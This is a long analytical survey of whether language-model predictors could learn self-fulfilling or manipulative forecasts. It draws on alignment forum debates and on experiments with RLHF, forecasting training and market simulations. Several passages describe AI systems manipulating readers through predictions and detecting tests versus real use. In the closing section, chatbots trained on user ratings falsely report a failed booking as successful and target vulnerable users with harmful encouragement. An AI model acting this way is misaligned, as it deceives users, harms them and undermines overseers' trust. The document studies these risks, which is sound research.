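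The argument that a fixed corpus removes the incentive assumes that the computer works as intended. Byrnes mentions row-hammering, which means accessing part of a memory chip so intensively that bits in neighbouring parts flip. A model whose calculations had this effect could in principle corrupt the record of its own loss. Ordinary gradient training offers some protection, because it differentiates the loss formula that the programmers wrote, not the corrupted number in memory, and so would not reinforce the trick. Trial and error relies on the recorded number, so it would keep the trick and improve it, much as Armstrong's oracle with 101 possible answers kept repeating its cheat. The training method therefore still matters in unusual cases like this, even when the corpus is fixed.

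A fixed corpus rules out more kinds of influence than a locked answer does. Byrnes imagines a learner that guesses share prices as they arrive while people secretly watch its guesses. Each price exists by the time the program grades the guess, and the guess can't change it. But the guesses can change later prices, which the learner also trains on. If it keeps predicting a rise, the people buy and the price rises. If it keeps predicting a fall, they do nothing, because they dislike betting against shares. Its predictions of a fall therefore often fail, and it gradually stops making them. With a dataset collected in advance, the learner's guesses can't affect any of the prices it trains on.

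In *Simulators*, the argument became part of a wider case against thinking of GPT as an agent. Janus had seen several people suggest that GPT might want to write text that would make its later predictions easier. Janus reasoned that if GPT were an agent that valued accurate prediction, we should expect it to seek easier prompts, try to improve itself and resist being shut down. But training never samples the model's output and scores the consequences, so the policy "lacks direct training incentives to control its prompt". Janus describes log loss as a measure that scores predictions "deontologically", by whether each one fits the text rather than by its consequences.

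Janus left open whether the argument holds for every future model, and listed "Will powerful models predict self-fulfilling prophecies?" among the open questions near the end of the essay. The argument assumes that the network pursues its training objective. If GPT instead developed preferences about the consequences of its output, janus thought it unclear whether those preferences would concern text prediction at all.

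In the post *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jozdien (2022) drew on work by Johannes Treutlein to compare a model graded only on existing text to a counterfactual oracle, which is graded only when nobody reads its answer. Jozdien argued that a model that took its own influence into account would do worse on existing text, so there would be "a constant gradient against" behaving that way. Jozdien's informal tests of GPT-3 seemed to fit this argument. When a question depended on how people would react to the model's own output, GPT-3 appeared to draw on typical human reactions to similar text and showed no sign of solving for a fixed point, though Jozdien thought a more powerful model might.

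Developers who rely on a fixed corpus for protection can't go on to train the model with human feedback, because the whole training signal has to come from text that already exists. The model may also do badly at predicting a future in which a great many people use it, because its answers help shape that future.

### What the argument proves

The training loss is an average over every position in the corpus:

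L(θ) = average of −log p(next token | preceding text, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's weights, which affect the probability inside the logarithm but not which texts go into the average. A model therefore cannot lower its training loss by changing what people do. The loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in the corpus.

By the same formula, two models with the same probabilities for every context in the corpus have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere, so the proof does not extend to new contexts. For example, one model might always predict as if nobody will read its answer, while another does the same on every training text but chooses a self-fulfilling answer whenever a prompt shows that people are about to act on it. The loss neither favours nor penalises the second model. Jozdien's constant gradient would correct a model that let its own influence distort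 its predictions of old documents, but not one that did so only in new situations.

In a reply under the 2021 post, Byrnes defined a behaviour as "incentivized" if a model that lacks it would score better by starting to do it a little, and better still by doing it more. By this definition, training on a fixed corpus does not incentivize a model to act on the world through its predictions. Byrnes inferred that training was unlikely to produce a model that does so, but called this inference "a low-confidence hunch".

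Evan Hubinger disagreed with the step, again because of inductive bias. He argued that a model that tries to affect the world could be the simplest one that fits the data. Byrnes doubted this for a text predictor. Real-world planning gets a robot more reward, so training favours it, but a predictor gets the same loss without it and should be simpler that way. The counterargument is that planning might not be a separate part that a model can leave out. A model that has the abilities prediction does require, such as modelling the world and searching among strategies, could need little more to plan. Hubinger said this was basically his objection. Byrnes thought it was probably wrong but wasn't very certain.

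## Could a model trained on a fixed corpus still do it in use?

The response function is constant while a model trains on a fixed corpus, but it stops being constant once people read the model's answers and act on them. Several researchers have described how the model could then start giving self-fulfilling answers, even though nothing in its training rewarded such answers.

### Three predictors with the same loss

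In the earlier election example, a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. A predictor that ignores its own influence forecasts 80 percent, the favourite's chance if it publishes no forecast. One that searches for a forecast that will still be correct after publication gives 73.4 percent, and one that uses its influence to get the best expected quadratic score gives about 68 percent.

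On an archive of past elections, all three give the same answers and have the same loss, so training does not select among them. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), call this underspecification. They call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it is predicting, and consequence-aware if it takes them into account.

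Training on a fixed archive also leaves open what kind of accuracy an oracle aims for. It might try to be as accurate as possible at the moment it answers, or it might try to turn out to have been right, in which case it would use any later opportunity to make an old forecast come true. It might aim to maximize its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer, and so try to attract a rapid stream of easy ones. An oracle can't change outcomes or attract questions in historical data, so all three kinds would do equally well in training.

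Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that historical data give a model no incentive to take its own influence into account, but no incentive to ignore it either, because the data contain no case where a prediction should have had an influence and didn't. The corpus does contain writing by people working out how forecasts will change events, and a model that learns to predict this writing may learn to reason the same way.

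The main reply is that training tends to find simple solutions. Hudson and Treutlein note that honest and score-maximising oracles both have to estimate the probabilities, but a score-maximiser must also calculate which prediction to announce. That extra step never improves its score in training, so the honest policy should be simpler to learn. An honest oracle also doesn't favour any particular fixed point, whereas a score-maximiser favours the most predictable one.

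This is a good argument against the predictor that announces 68 percent. It is less useful for choosing between the other two, because a predictor can honestly report what it expects whether or not it counts its own report among the things that will happen. Hudson and Treutlein say the simplicity advantage gives only "some reason to believe" in honest reporting. When a reader objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default, one of the two researchers agreed that this was more likely than not, but said that no gradient pushes towards myopia and nobody can yet test for it reliably. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) still lists generalisation from purely historical data as one way a model could come to exploit its influence.

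### Byrnes's two examples

Steven Byrnes described a more specific mechanism in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019), the post that made him less confident in the fixed-corpus argument. He assumes that a good predictor considers several accounts of what a file contains and how it will continue, picks the most coherent one, and uses it to predict the next word. Training rewards this even though it grades only the next word. For example, a viewer who recognises that a commercial break is starting can predict the next frame, and has also implicitly predicted the next few minutes.

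In the first example, researchers ask a model to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is". They then give it journal articles about the material it names, so that it can answer more detailed questions later. The model's predictions take this arrangement into account. The two candidates are pyrite and hematite. Articles about pyrite tend to be strange and implausible, while those about hematite are clear and sensible. The answer "pyrite" would therefore be followed by text that looks unlikely, so the model may answer "hematite" instead.

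For example, suppose the model would give pyrite a 60 percent chance and hematite 40 based on the evidence alone. Suppose also that articles as odd as the pyrite ones make up 1 percent of the text it usually sees, and articles as clear as the hematite ones make up 20 percent. If the model multiplies the two figures for each material, it gets 0.006 for pyrite and 0.08 for hematite. It would then give hematite a 93 percent chance instead of 40, because of what its answer would lead people to show it.

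In the second example, the model is completing "Today, the EU passed a law". It could continue with corn subsidies, or with a plea for help from somebody trapped in a computer chip who needs the next input to be zeros, followed by a long run of zeros. The plea is very unlikely in a news report, but if the model predicts that somebody will read it and comply, it can give each following zero a high probability. A hundred ordinary tokens with an average log loss of 3 have a total loss of 300. If the plea takes ten tokens with an average loss of 8, and each of the next ninety zeros has a loss of 0.1, the total is only 89, so the manipulative text is far more probable as a whole. Byrnes thought this would be most likely in the middle of a very confusing file, where no innocent continuation looked plausible either.

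A commenter called interstice objected to each example on different grounds. They argued that the probabilities in the solar cell example are inconsistent. If the researchers always supply an article on the material the model names, then some article about pyrite is certain to follow the answer "pyrite", however odd each article is. The correct calculation multiplies pyrite's 60 percent by 1, which leaves it at 60 percent. According to interstice, consistency isn't hard to achieve, since even a simple network that predicts each token from the preceding ones defines a consistent distribution over whole texts.

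In the EU law example, interstice relied on the fact that gradient descent only moves a model towards the text it observed. The first words of the plea are bad predictions at that point in the text, so training weakens whatever produced them, even if the zeros that might have followed would have been easy to predict.

Byrnes accepted that the solar-cell reasoning was illogical and added a note to the post, but still expected practical systems to make the mistake sometimes. If a model rates X likely and Y unlikely, and is then given evidence that X causes Y, it should raise its estimate of Y. If it lowers its estimate of X instead, the consequences of its answer are influencing the answer. People often make this error, and a model that can't trace why it rated something unlikely may have no reliable way to determine which estimate to change.

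Byrnes accepted the gradient argument that training would not reward a policy of seeking easier data. But he worried that the behaviour could arise as a side effect of habits that training does reward, such as looking for patterns in all available information, seeking anything that bears on the upcoming text, and choosing an interpretation that covers a long passage. A model with these habits might work out its own situation and apply what it had learned.

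Another commenter agreed with interstice that searching for sensible futures does not help a system that learns only the probability of the next token given the preceding ones. The commenter thought it might help a system that fills in blanks anywhere in a text or searches for explanations of what it has read, but was not convinced that training would encourage strategic behaviour.

Byrnes's error is still possible in a GPT-style model, but only in a narrow set of cases. The model gives a probability for "pyrite" before any article exists, so the error would have to occur within the calculation of that one number. Training would correct it wherever the corpus contains similar sentences. It could survive only in situations the corpus doesn't cover, such as when a model's answers determine what it reads next. Byrnes thought developers could stop a model from learning about this arrangement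 by experience, for example by fixing its training data in advance, but stopping it from inferring the arrangement from what it has read about how people use AI seemed "a lot harder".

### How a program chooses the text

interstice's reply on the solar cell has a condition, which is that the program draws its text at random from the model's probabilities. The three-token corpus from the fixed-corpus argument shows why this matters. In that corpus, 40 percent of documents read "Ha ha ha", and four texts starting with "We" make up 15 percent each. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will produce very different text under different methods of choosing.

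| Method | Share of texts starting with "Ha" |
|---|---|
| Draw each token from the model's probabilities | 40% |
| Always take the likeliest next token | 0% |
| Square and rescale the probabilities of each token, then draw | 31% |
| Square and rescale the probabilities of whole texts, then draw | 64% |
| Find the single likeliest text | 100% |

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains the difference between the third and fourth methods. Drawing each token from the model's own probabilities produces whole texts at exactly the frequencies the model assigns them. Squaring the probabilities one token at a time is a form of low-temperature sampling, a common way to make output less random. It favours "We" because that is the more likely first word. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts favours "Ha" because everything after it is certain, while the probability of "We" is divided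 among four endings.

Byrnes expected this effect to be a second source of manipulative answers. Suppose the model gives "pyrite" a 60 percent chance, followed by any of 500 equally likely articles, and "hematite" a 40 percent chance, always followed by the same article. Each complete text containing "pyrite" then has a probability of 0.12 percent, while the single text containing "hematite" has a probability of 40 percent. A program that searches for the most likely text chooses "hematite", even though all the model's probabilities are correct and consistent. Plain sampling answers "pyrite" 60 percent of the time.

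The search is biased towards predictable outcomes, like the intern's machine in Demski's story, though this bias did not come from training. But it can select for those outcomes only if the text it searches over includes people's reactions to the answer. A search over only the words of the answer would favour predictable prose, which is a smaller problem.

Such searches produce predictable prose, which has been enough to discourage developers from using them for open-ended writing. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that methods such as beam search, which look for highly probable text, produce writing that is bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. It recommended sampling from the more likely tokens instead.

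For reasoning problems, developers have more to gain from favouring probable whole texts. Karan and Du did this with models that had received no reinforcement learning. On mathematics, programming and science questions, these models nearly matched or exceeded versions trained with it. The method repeatedly rewrites part of a text and usually keeps the more probable version, because calculating the exact probabilities would mean going through every possible text. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that samplers of this kind don't accurately reproduce the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. That limits the bias towards predictable endings for now, but people are working on better samplers because the bias is useful.

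### Mistaking a sample for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a separate problem with plain sampling, using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show the expert's choices but not what the expert knew. As a passive predictor, the model does well. It gives each box a 50 percent chance, sees the expert open box 1, and correctly infers that the prize is there.

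Now the model has to choose a box itself. It draws one at random from its prediction of what the expert would do, and gets box 1. If it treats this choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it assigns a 100 percent probability to the prize being in box 1, though the true chance is still 50 percent. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had drawn that instead. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The remedy is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, which can affect what happens next but is no evidence about what was already true. This requires knowing which things cause which, and the records alone may not be enough to learn that.

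A text predictor could make the same mistake with a forecast. Suppose one in five analysts' reports on banks in a certain position opens by saying the bank will fail, and the analysts who wrote those reports had seen the accounts. A model that writes such reports will open the same way one time in five. It may then continue as though the report's author had seen the accounts too, and give confident details of losses. If depositors believe the report, the bank could fail because the model happened to sample that opening.

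This can happen without the model having any preference for accuracy or predictability, or any information that somebody will read the report. The danger is smaller if the prompt already contains what the analysts knew, because the model's own sentence then adds nothing that the model could wrongly treat as evidence. A user can also read off the probability of failure directly (20 percent in this case) instead of asking for a full report.

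### Belief in an accurate predictor

Byrnes hoped that a model could be safe if it didn't know that it existed or that its outputs affected anything. John Maxwell disagreed in a follow-up to the 2019 post on "dualist" predictors, which represent themselves as just another object in the world. He argued that even a model that knew neither of these things might reach a self-fulfilling answer if it believed that some predictor was always right.

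In the election, for example, the model might assume that a newspaper will publish a forecast by a famously accurate machine. It first considers an announcement of 80 percent for the favourite. That announcement would lower the favourite's chance to 69 percent, and the model assumes the machine is never wrong, so it changes the announcement to 69. Announcing 69 would raise the chance to 76 percent, so the model revises the announcement again. The announcement moves through 76, 72 and 74 percent and settles at 73.4, where it matches the chance it would produce. If the famous machine is the model itself, the model has found its own fixed point without identifying the machine's forecast as its own answer.

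Byrnes asked how this would work with two identical machines, A and B, each with full information about the other and none about itself. Maxwell answered that A might write a story about the future and keep revising it to make it more plausible. If an important person is about to consult B, a story looks implausible if it leaves out B's forecast or if that forecast is wrong. The revisions can therefore end with a forecast by B that comes true because people heard it. A beam search could produce the same result by starting with a million possible forecasts and discarding every story in which the forecast fails.

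While writing this out, Maxwell realised it wouldn't necessarily happen. Correcting the forecast to match events can make the events implausible, so a series of small improvements might get stuck. Maxwell still thought a good enough search would tend to find a fixed point, since stories with one are among the most plausible. Byrnes accepted the argument and suggested asking only questions that don't involve any such predictor.

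A commenter showed that the model's beliefs about the machine it runs on could also determine which fixed point it chose. Suppose a predictor believes that the metal box on its owner's desk, which is in fact the predictor itself, always makes the self-fulfilling prophecy that leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks whether some digital records will survive for a hundred years. Their survival depends on how well the owner protects them, which depends on the box's answer. The predictor expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because an owner who distrusts digital records buys more paper and paperclips. It therefore gives that probability, and its belief about the box turns out to be true.

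These arguments depend on a belief that human writing doesn't support very well, since the forecasters in a corpus are often wrong. They also require the model to have a way to revise its forecast. A model that writes strictly from left to right states its forecast before describing the consequences. However, a model that drafts its reasoning before answering could revise a forecast several times in ordinary text, and might do so simply because careful human forecasters do.

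Hubinger and colleagues expect the problem to grow as predictive models become common, because a model that predicts the future will then have to predict the outputs of other models, including models that are predicting its own. They describe several ways it might do this. It could follow the chain of predictions for a few steps and then substitute a guess, which isn't necessarily dangerous but leaves open where the guess comes from. It could also solve for a fixed point directly, and if it optimized for accuracy, it would choose one whose outcome was almost inevitable. This worries them because dead people are easier to predict than living ones, and highly predictable worlds in general are seldom good.

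People would probably refuse to carry out a plan if the model predicted that it would end in disaster, which rules out some bad fixed points. Hubinger and colleagues answer that people would still act on a prediction that looks good to them, and they may judge the distant future badly. Sometimes even a prediction of an obviously bad outcome would fulfil itself. If a trusted model predicts that a company's share price will fall, each shareholder does better by selling, although they would all prefer the price to stay up.

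Hubinger and colleagues suggest, among other things, asking only about the past, which an answer can't change. But the model would still have information that it was later built, and this might skew every account of the past toward events that lead to its creation. It might also predict that similar models will give similar answers, and output an answer that comes true if they all give it. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a model that doesn't take the consequences of its answers into account, but they doubt that ordinary training would produce one, because those consequences take so many forms.

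### Would a simple model recognise itself?

Evan Hubinger had already disputed Maxwell's assumption that a predictor would be dualist by default. He argued that if the training data include enough information about the predictor, it has to form some model of itself. It would then hold the same information twice, once in the mechanism that makes its predictions and once in its model of a machine that makes such predictions. Training favours simple models, so Hubinger expected it to produce a single mechanism that served both purposes. Maxwell had called this kind of self-identification an "ego" and thought it would require special code.

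Maxwell replied that a learning algorithm doesn't automatically gain knowledge of itself, just as having a brain doesn't make anybody a neuroscientist. A program that compresses files has no special advantage when it compresses its own source code. Hubinger answered that the comparison didn't fit modern networks. The compression program's method is fixed code outside the file, whereas a model such as GPT-2 learns nearly everything about how to predict, so the information it uses to predict and the information about how it predicts would both be in its weights. Maxwell then said that a network trained on text would be terrible at predicting its own weights. Hubinger thought this was irrelevant, because the model would need only information about what it tends to predict, which its existing machinery could supply.

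By the end, Maxwell accepted that a model might find itself unusually easy to predict, but still denied that it would recognise itself. People assume that a new stapler works like others they have seen without concluding that all staplers are the same object. Hubinger continued to think that the pressure towards simplicity ruled out a dualist model.

They were arguing about two different steps. Hubinger's argument makes it plausible that a model would reuse its own machinery to predict what a machine like itself would say. To give a self-fulfilling answer, the model would also have to treat the answer it is producing as the one people will read. Reusing the machinery makes this second step easier but doesn't guarantee it. A corpus collected before a model exists also contains no text by that model, although it may contain a lot by its predecessors.

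### Do current models know when people are reading?

Recent experiments partly test both steps. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain language models were about the next token while reading their own text and other models' text. A model that recognised its own writing might continue it with more confidence. Before any fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3 was essentially as uncertain when reading its own text as when reading other models' text, as we would expect if training on a corpus gives a model no reason to recognise its own output.

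The difference appeared when developers fine-tuned the model on examples of an assistant's replies, but only in text marked as the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning then made it larger. The difference was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion.

G. and Lindsey found it surprising that the first two stages were enough, since neither trains a model on replies it has just produced. A model can therefore acquire a form of self-recognition without being trained on the effects of its own answers. This means that fixing all training data in advance gives less protection than a developer might expect if the data include an assistant's replies. The recognition may be quite shallow, since part of it comes from an internal signal of how surprising each new token is,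 which is usually low for the model's own text.

When researchers ask models directly whether they wrote a text, the results vary widely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites some studies in which models could pick out their own writing and another in which they chose the answer they judged best. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into a model's earlier replies and asked whether it had written everything itself. When the inserted text contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences, the model detected it in 9 to 35 percent of cases, depending on where the text was, with no false positives. With the most effective way of asking, it detected 95 percent of changes to its reasoning. But models also relied on accidental clues such as hidden formatting tags, and some were more likely to claim work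 as their own if it had succeeded.

Other researchers have tested whether models can tell real use from a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined also showed different internal activity for the two kinds of prompt.

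*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check at OpenAI. When asked to classify whole transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5 percent of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from standard evaluations. It relied mainly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. In real conversations, the model's reasoning mentioned the oversight process only 0.12 percent of the time. Current models can thus usually recognise real use when asked, but they seldom raise the subject themselves.

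This supports one premise of Byrnes's argument, that a model could work out from general knowledge that people read its answers. A chatbot hardly needs to infer this, since its prompt normally marks user and assistant turns. However, all the models in the tests of real use had been fine-tuned as assistants, so the results are weak evidence about a model trained only to predict a corpus. The models also only had to classify text, and a model could do that without making self-fulfilling forecasts, which require it to estimate how readers will respond and let that estimate change its answer.

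## What changes when a language model learns from the effects of its own outputs?

Training on a fixed corpus does not reward a language model for influencing the world. But developers usually then train the model on ratings of its own answers, and some also use feedback from users or forecasting questions that later events resolve. New models also train on web text that earlier models wrote or influenced.

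When a language model learns from the effects of its own forecasts, the training signal has two terms. The fitting term pushes the forecast towards the true chance of the event, and the moving term rewards changing that chance.

| Source of the training signal | Can an output change what it is graded on? | Terms that operate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed corpus | No | Fitting |
| Ratings of the model's answers | Yes, by swaying the rater | Moving |
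| Forecasts of events already settled | No | Fitting |
| Live forecasts that nobody reads | No | Fitting |
| Live forecasts that people act on | Yes | Fitting, plus moving under some methods |
| Feedback from users | Yes, by changing what users think or do | Moving |
| Later corpora with model-written text | Only for the next model | Fitting |

### Ratings of a model's own answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers to prompts, people or another model rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The model now supplies its own context, so in the three-token example it could choose "Ha" and get the easy ending.

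Whether this benefits the model depends on the reward. If a good rating earns one point and a bad rating none, the model's stake in a good rating, g, is one point whatever it writes, so g′ and the fitting term are both zero. The remaining moving term rewards anything that raises the chance of a good rating. Accuracy helps only if the rater recognises and values it, and text earns nothing extra for being predictable.

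Automated checks give a model less room to influence how its answers are scored. If a program compares the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, persuasive wording can't change the result. The model can still influence its own later text, so training rewards early steps that make a correct final answer more likely. Developers also do some tuning offline, for example with a fixed collection of answers that people have already compared.

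Models tuned by RLHF write text that they can predict easily. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions tuned by RLHF. The tuned versions were worse at predicting existing text, even the kind of chat data that tuning should help with, and further training on the same datasets did not close the gap. But they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 on their own text. The base models' average was well below 0.7 on both existing text and their own.

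Li and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. For a typical prompt, about 60 of the tuned model's 100 answers contained the same ten-word sequence. Longer identical passages recurred in the same order, like the headings of an outline. They suggest that these repeated passages help the model plan a long answer, and that any system acting over many steps has to keep its own future actions predictable. The tuned model's lower variety did not fully explain its greater confidence, because the base model was still less confident when the researchers adjusted the sampling to make both models' text about equally varied.

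This resembles the intern's prediction in Demski's story that a machine would make its world easier to predict. But the model was rewarded for ratings, and training may have concentrated its output on a few phrasings because raters liked them. The only part of its world that became more predictable was its own prose. The results are better evidence that a tuned model controls its context than that it has learned to make forecasts come true.

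### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Developers can also reward a model directly for accurate forecasts. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward for a forecast p was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

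Turtel and colleagues call this training "online" because the model saw each question once, in chronological order. But the events had all happened before training began, so no forecast could change the outcome y, which made the moving term zero.

The test covered 1,265 later questions. The original model had an average penalty of 0.215. The best trained version, which combined seven forecasts and had also learned from 100,000 automatically generated questions, had a penalty of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. In simulated trading of one share per question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39. The simulated bets couldn't move prices as real trades might.

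One version learned to exaggerate even though its forecasts could not affect the outcomes. It used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several forecasts for the same question, compares each one's reward with the group average, and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Turtel and colleagues explain that this division removes the extra penalty for large mistakes.

The crowdfunding campaign shows how this can happen. When the forecast was 80 percent, a success pushed it up by 0.8 and a failure pushed it down by 3.2. If the sampled forecasts are close together, dividing by the spread makes the two pushes about equal. A forecast of 80 percent will then rise whenever success is more likely than failure, even if the true chance stays at 60 percent. In the experiment, 39.3 percent of forecasts from the version with this division were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale,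 compared with 7.9 percent from a version without it. Extreme forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a model is using its influence, unless somebody compares them with its forecasts of events it cannot affect.

More recent forecasters also search for their own evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with web search on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions, using filters to hide pages published after each question's cutoff date. The model's calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent, and it beat four frontier models in the same set-up, including Claude Opus 4.5. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also trains a model on events with known outcomes and hides later information from it.

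Training on settled events keeps the outcomes fixed, but developers also do it because it gives them feedback sooner. *OpenForecaster* explains that a model forecasting real future events would get no useful signal for weeks or more. That delay could keep developers training forecasting models offline even if they never worried about self-fulfilling predictions, though not for questions that resolve quickly.

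### Live forecasts

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on questions about the following day. Their system generated about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites and kept 500. At 8 p.m. each day, each model searched the web and made four forecasts per question. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated the same reward Turtel and colleagues had used, and updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training.

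In this set-up, the outcome comes after the forecast, so the forecast could in principle affect it. But the training loop stores each forecast until the outcome arrives and never shows it to the public, so the moving term is still effectively zero. For many questions, it would stay at zero even if the forecasts were public. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range, which no forecast will change. But another, from the project's daily benchmark, is which words Google will use in its next earnings call. The speakers could read that forecast if it were public and change their script.

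Even if people acted on the forecasts, the training method would affect whether the model was rewarded for influencing outcomes. All four forecasts for a question are scored against the same outcome, and GRPO rewards each one only for beating the group's average. If one forecast makes the event easier to predict, the other three benefit too. Demski raises a similar objection about evolutionary algorithms.

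Suppose the four forecasts for a crowdfunding campaign are 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent, and the website publishes their average, 65 percent. The campaign's true chance is then 62.5 percent. The table compares each forecast's expected penalty in this case with its expected penalty if the website published each forecast for a separate campaign of the same kind.

| Forecast | Penalty if all four share one campaign | Penalty if each has its own campaign |
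|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.235 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| 80% | 0.265 | 0.220 |

The 60 percent forecast does best when the forecasts share a campaign, because it is closest to the true chance, but the 80 percent forecast does best when each has its own campaign, because it makes its campaign more predictable. The moving term is almost absent in the first case and fully present in the second. It would also return if the algorithm compared each reward with a typical score learned from earlier questions, because it would then reward a forecast for making its event unusually easy to predict.

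Choosing between versions of a model raises the same problem. Han and colleagues tested the original model and all eight daily versions on the same 500 questions on the same day, so no version had the advantage of easier events. If a developer instead kept the version that scored best on the public forecasts it made on its own day, the developer would also select for influence, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

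It is unclear how many people already act on forecasts by language models. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the top AI systems are approaching the accuracy of the best human forecasters on geopolitics and current affairs, which gives people a reason to use them. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* recommends much more reinforcement learning on forecasting, so that organisations can choose between actions by forecasting the results of each. Forecasts used this way would directly affect events.

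Models may also influence one another's forecasts. Han and colleagues note that forecasting systems typically don't exclude betting sites from their searches. If some models trade on those sites, others will read prices that the first group helped to set. Each forecast might have only a small effect, but many similar ones could push a price in the same direction.

### Markets in which forecasts set the price

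Economists have tested language models in simulated markets where forecasts directly affect the outcome. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, adapted an experiment designed for people. Six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more for smaller errors. In one market, higher forecasts raised the price:

price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3) + a small random amount.

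In the other market, higher forecasts lowered it:

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast) + a small random amount.

Both markets have a single fixed point at 60. If all six models forecast 80 in the first market, the price will be about 79 and each model will earn about 98 percent of the maximum. If they all forecast 80 in the second market, the price will fall to about 41 and they will earn nothing. A shared mistake therefore reduces the models' earnings much more when their forecasts defeat themselves than when they nearly fulfil themselves.

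In the first market, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long swings that resembled bubbles. In its written reasoning, it usually predicted that a recent trend would continue. In the second market, GPT-4 reached 60 within 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 took about 25, compared with about 10 for people. GPT-4 failed to settle in either market when it could see only its most recent reasoning. The models were mostly extrapolating from past prices, and the market determined whether those forecasts were self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

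Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a similar market to test 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 Mini and Google's Gemini-3-Flash. They told the models that higher forecasts increased demand for the asset but did not give them the price formula. To set the price in each round, they added 3 to the average forecast of the next price and divided the sum by 1.05.

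Everyone's forecasts can be correct in this market if the price stays at 60, but also in any bubble where the price's excess over 60 grows by 5 percent a round. For example, prices of 70, 70.50 and about 71.03 would fulfil forecasts of those prices. The bubble can continue until forecasts reach their limit of 1,000. Before then, accurate forecasts earn the same in the bubble as at 60, so the payments don't determine which path the models will take.

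Some frontier models settled on 60, while other models formed bubbles, with prices above 300 for at least three rounds. When different models traded together, the same set-up sometimes led to stability and sometimes to repeated bubbles. Frontier models that normally forecast 60 followed trends when the other participants did. Gemini-3-Flash appeared to reason about what the others would forecast, which raised its earnings but made the market more volatile.

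Language models can produce self-fulfilling forecasts when instructions and payments direct them to be accurate. But neither experiment trained the models on the results, so training could not have reinforced a habit of using their influence over outcomes. The payments also gave the models no reason to sacrifice accuracy for predictability, because an accurate forecast earned the full amount at any price, apart from random variation that was the same at every price. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train a language model on the accuracy of forecasts that affect their own outcomes, with a scoring rule that rewards some outcomes more than others.

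### Feedback from users

The closest training experiment rewards a chatbot for user satisfaction instead of accuracy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly collected conversations between a chatbot and users simulated by other language models, labelled the conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and trained the chatbot on the labels. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

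In one set of simulated conversations, a user was unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The user heard the chatbot's advice, made a decision, and then continued the conversation. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would have a good experience, which could improve their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. The ratings improved because the advice had changed what users did.

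Training on user ratings could reward self-fulfilling forecasts if, for example, a user followed a diet because the chatbot predicted it would work, lost weight and then gave a good rating. But the user might be just as pleased with a comforting forecast that was wrong. One chatbot trained this way learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the simulated booking tool had failed, because users couldn't see the error and gave better ratings for good news. A reward for accuracy would have penalised that answer.

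In simulated therapy conversations by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot also learned which users to influence. Only 2 percent of the users were likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot identified them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while treating the others appropriately. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Similar behavior in a forecasting model could be hard to find if it appeared only with readers who were likely to act on the forecast.

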